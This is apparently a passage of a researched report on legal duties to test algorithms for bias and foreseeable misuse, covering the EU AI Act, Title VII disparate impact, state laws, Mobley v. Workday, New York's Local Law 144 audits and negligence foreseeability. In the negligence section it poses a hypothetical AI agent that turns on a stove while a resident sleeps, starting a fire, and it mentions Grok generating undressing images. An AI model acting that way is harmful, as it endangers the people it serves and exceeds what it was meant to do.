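Calculating a success rate for warnings would require complete counts of both outcomes in the first row. Large incident datasets cannot provide those counts because they record harms but not warnings that did not come true. Warnings that people heeded cannot be scored either. Amsterdam stopped its welfare model, so nobody can say whether its opponents were right about the damage it would have done.

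An organisation can at least measure its own record of handling warnings. It would have to log every warning on the day it arrives, name the person responsible for answering it, and later note what that person did and what happened, even for warnings people would otherwise forget.

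## What the law requires, and how it has been enforced

Few laws in force in December 2026 explicitly require anyone to test an algorithm for bias or forecast its misuse. Most regulate the results of using an algorithm, so an organisation that never tested its algorithm can still lose a discrimination case.

| Law | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Bias checks on data, risk management that covers foreseeable misuse, and impact assessments by some deployers | Starts on 2 December 2027 for most systems that score people |
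| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | No sale or use of ten kinds of system | Eight bans in force since February 2025, two since 2 December 2026 |
| Title VII (United States) | No unjustified disparate impact in employment | In force, but federal agencies have orders not to rely on disparate impact |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | No use of AI with a discriminatory effect in employment, and notice to employees | In force since January 2026 |
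| New York City's Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit of some hiring tools | In effect since July 2023 |

### The EU's postponed duties

The AI Act's high-risk list includes tools for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider of such a tool must identify the known and foreseeable risks of its intended use, then evaluate the risks of both that use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Before selling the tool, the provider must test it against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. The Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider. A provider could choose equal precision or equal false positive rates, but it could not switch after seeing the results. The choice can change the outcome, since COMPAS passed one of these tests and failed the other.

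The duty to consider misuse covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. According to the Act's preamble, which DATUREX reprints, providers need not give a system extra training to deal with foreseeable misuse, though the preamble encourages them to consider it. The vendor of a benefits model could therefore be expected to log staff searches and warn that a score is not proof of fraud, but it could do much less about a city that sends the scores to an immigration service.

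The data rules on the European Commission's *Article 10* page require providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and to take steps to correct them. Providers must also state what they assume the data measure. For example, a developer who used medical costs as a proxy for illness would have to write that assumption down. The article does not require equal selection rates or equal error rates.

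Testers often lack data on race or health because European privacy law restricts its use. In July 2026 the European Union widened an exception for bias testing to cover deployers and systems outside the high-risk list. Under the exception, testers may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also keep it from other parties, delete it afterwards and record why they needed it. The ban on sharing may force outside auditors to run their tests through the audited organisation's staff.

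Some deployers also have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance tools. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education, health care and housing as examples of public services. An ordinary private employer with a hiring tool is exempt. The assessment has six parts:

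1. How the deployer will use the system.
2. For how long and how often.
3. Which groups it is likely to affect.
4. What specific harms they could suffer.
5. How people will oversee it.
6. What the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer must send the results to a national authority. None of the six parts mentions misuse, so a city could complete the form without considering that employees might use the system to look up their ex-partners.

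All these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A redesign to correct a bias could count as a significant change, which gives the provider of an older hiring tool a reason not to correct it.

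Older laws apply in the meantime. In 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data in the childcare benefits affair.

### What the EU already prohibits

The AI Act's bans carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. One ban covers social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. *Prohibited practices*, a summary of the Commission's non-binding guidelines by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from irrelevant data such as ethnic origin. Another ban covers predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. It does not cover forecasts about places,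 so it would not apply to PredPol's maps.

The two newest bans, on AI-made intimate images of real people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, come closest to a legal duty to forecast abuse. Under the European Union text, a provider breaks the law if its system is meant to produce such material. It also breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that it observes or others report.

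The ban on intimate images applies only to realistic pictures that expose intimate parts or show sexual activity, so it would not cover many of the pictures that Grok made of women in bikinis.

National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Enforcement can begin only where governments have set up those authorities (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

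### Disparate impact in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Since 1991 its text has set out how to prove disparate impact. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's needs with less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

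Suppose a screening model passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, and the employer proves that its scores predict job performance. If the vendor also built an equally accurate version that passes 45 percent of each group, a plaintiff could still win by pointing to that version. The employer could not lower the cutoff just for women, because Title VII also forbids different cutoffs by race or sex.

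On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies not to rely on disparate impact when they enforce civil rights law. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination* points out that private lawsuits can continue. But plaintiffs lose the support of well-funded federal agencies, and individual applicants rarely have the data to show that a practice caused a disparity.

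The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, has moved to withdraw the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. National Law Review reports that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Constangy's *The Big Ten* describes a separate proposal to end the record-keeping associated with the guidelines. Withdrawal would not change Title VII, but employers would lose the EEOC's guidance on complying with it.

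The EEOC also proposed in July 2026 to stop collecting yearly reports on the race and sex of companies' employees. It voted to end the requirement on 8 December, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* quotes the chair, Andrea Lucas, as arguing that the reports conflict with Title VII's requirement that employment practices be "colorblind". She also argued that the agency can still demand records in an investigation. A group of former officials objected to losing the data, and Seyfarth reports that Commissioner Kotagal defended the data as useful for finding disparate impact.

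The loss of these reports matters less for testing hiring software than the record-keeping proposal does, because the reports cover employees, and calculating an impact ratio requires the number of applicants from each group.

These steps reflect an older disagreement about disparate impact. Critics argue that it pushes employers towards quotas, because proportional hiring is the safest way to avoid a lawsuit. Supporters reply that without it, a rule that needlessly excludes a group would be legal unless someone could prove intent to discriminate. Their argument is especially strong for algorithms, since a model can learn to use proxies for race without anyone intending it.

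### State laws

In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026. It bans employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, but the state has postponed the rules on how to do so. Illinois does not require a bias audit.

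California's regulations on automated hiring systems took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to these systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. They also make evidence of bias testing, or its absence, relevant in a discrimination case. Connecticut will let courts consider such evidence from October 2027.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, which would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. In August 2025 legislators delayed it until 30 June 2026 so they could reconsider it. Summaries of the 2024 version may be out of date, so employers in Colorado are better off checking the current text.

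### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit over hiring software tests whether a vendor can be liable along with the employers that use its product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. Law and the Workplace's *AI bias lawsuit against Workday reaches next stage* (2025) summarises his claim that Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact by race, age and disability.

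Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, so Mobley argues that it acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco allowed this argument to go ahead. It reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the task of rejecting candidates, a traditional part of hiring, and that using software for this made no difference. The court rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency.

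In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of a group. The proposed group covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations" (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*). Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this step a low bar. Defendants usually ask the court to break up the group after the two sides exchange evidence, and the court then looks more closely (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

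Workday has also tried to have parts of the case thrown out. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing concludes that an order of 6 March 2026 changed little. Workday has argued that California's civil rights laws do not apply, an argument the judge called "odd" in June, according to Law360. A hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is set for March 2027.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates against anyone. As Bussing explains, a motion to dismiss tests whether a complaint would have a legal basis if everything in it were true. Proving the claim will require selection rates by age, and the two sides will probably dispute whether to pool those rates across employers. Pooling hid disparities in the Pymetrics data.

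### New York's mandatory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of compulsory bias audits. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion in the city must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require tests for age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

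For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 66 of 120 men and 34 of 80 women score above it. The rates are 55 and 42.5 percent, a ratio of 0.77. If the employer interviews only the top ten candidates, and nine of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.17, which the required calculation would not show.

Few employers have published audits. For a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

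DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. If a recruiter combines a software score with experience and an interview, the employer needs an audit when the score counts for 40 percent and the others for 30 percent each, but not when all three count equally. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and publishing a poor ratio could invite a lawsuit, so an employer has good reason to decide that the law does not apply.

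Enforcement has done little to offset this. In December 2025 the State Comptroller reported on the city's first two years of enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. These are unproven, and one company may account for several.

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but received very few. Rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, and 75 percent of auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. Better enforcement would not change the coverage test, which depends on how much weight a tool carries in the hiring decision. A rule that covered any tool used to rank or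 reject candidates would be easier to check.

### Foreseeability in negligence law

People injured by a careless act can sue for negligence, and in the United States they usually have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that courts consider this at three stages:

1. Duty: a judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person any care.
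2. Breach: a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable precautions, given how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was.
3. Proximate cause: a jury decides whether the injury was the same general kind of harm as the foreseeable risk.

The outcome can depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. Abungu imagines an AI agent that controls household devices and turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep, starting a fire. The resident's lawyer would say that software in control of a stove could foreseeably cause a fire. The developer's lawyer would say that nobody could have predicted the chain of events that led this agent to turn on this stove. If the judge accepts the developer's narrower description at the duty stage, the case ends before a jury hears it.

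Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage, while most states keep it and examine the particular injury or risk. A few consider only the general type of harm. Abungu argues that courts should treat physical injury from an autonomous agent's malfunction, misalignment or misuse as a foreseeable category, because developers chose to build systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. One objection is that such a broad category would make almost every injury foreseeable. In response, Abungu would keep the detailed examination of facts at the other two stages, which would send more cases to juries without guaranteeing that plaintiffs win.

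The breach stage is where records of testing matter most. In a 1947 case about a barge, the judge Learned Hand described carelessness as failing to take a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a $20,000 safeguard would have prevented a 1 percent chance of a $5 million injury, omitting it looks careless because the expected loss is $50,000. Juries rarely do this calculation, but lawyers argue about the same three quantities.

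In a lawsuit, an injured person can use a test report to show that the developer knew about a risk, and the developer can use it to show that it looked for risks and acted on what it found. Avoiding tests offers little protection, because courts also consider what a reasonable developer should have known. After the public warnings about Grok, for example, a company that makes an image generator would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen requests to undress people in photos.

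DLA Piper suggests having lawyers conduct a confidential review of existing bias audits. That may keep the findings from an opponent, but a company that wants to cite them in its defence will probably have to disclose them.

Abungu's analysis concerns physical and psychological injury. Someone who loses only a job opportunity would normally sue under discrimination law instead.

### What a defensible file should contain

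An organisation should date every entry, because courts judge a decision by what people knew when they made it.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The system's purpose, its limits and each version in use | Whether a harmful use was misuse, and which model made a decision |
| How much weight staff give the output | Whether a law such as Local Law 144 applies |
| The metrics and thresholds, fixed before testing | That nobody chose a measure to suit the result |
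| Counts and rates for each group and each position, with margins of error | Whether a disparity exists and how certain it is |
| Evidence that the scores predict job performance, or another legitimate aim | Job-relatedness and business necessity |
| Alternative models and cutoffs, with reasons for rejecting them | Whether a less discriminatory option was available |
| Possible misuses, with the safeguard for each or the reason for having none | What the organisation foresaw and whether its precautions were reasonable |
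| Warnings, complaints and incidents, with the response to each | Whether the organisation acted on what it learned |
| Why testers needed sensitive data, and when they deleted it | Compliance with European privacy rules |

The file should also include unfavourable results and what the organisation did about them. A recorded disparity that nobody followed up can badly damage a defence, but deleting the record once a lawsuit is likely can bring separate penalties.
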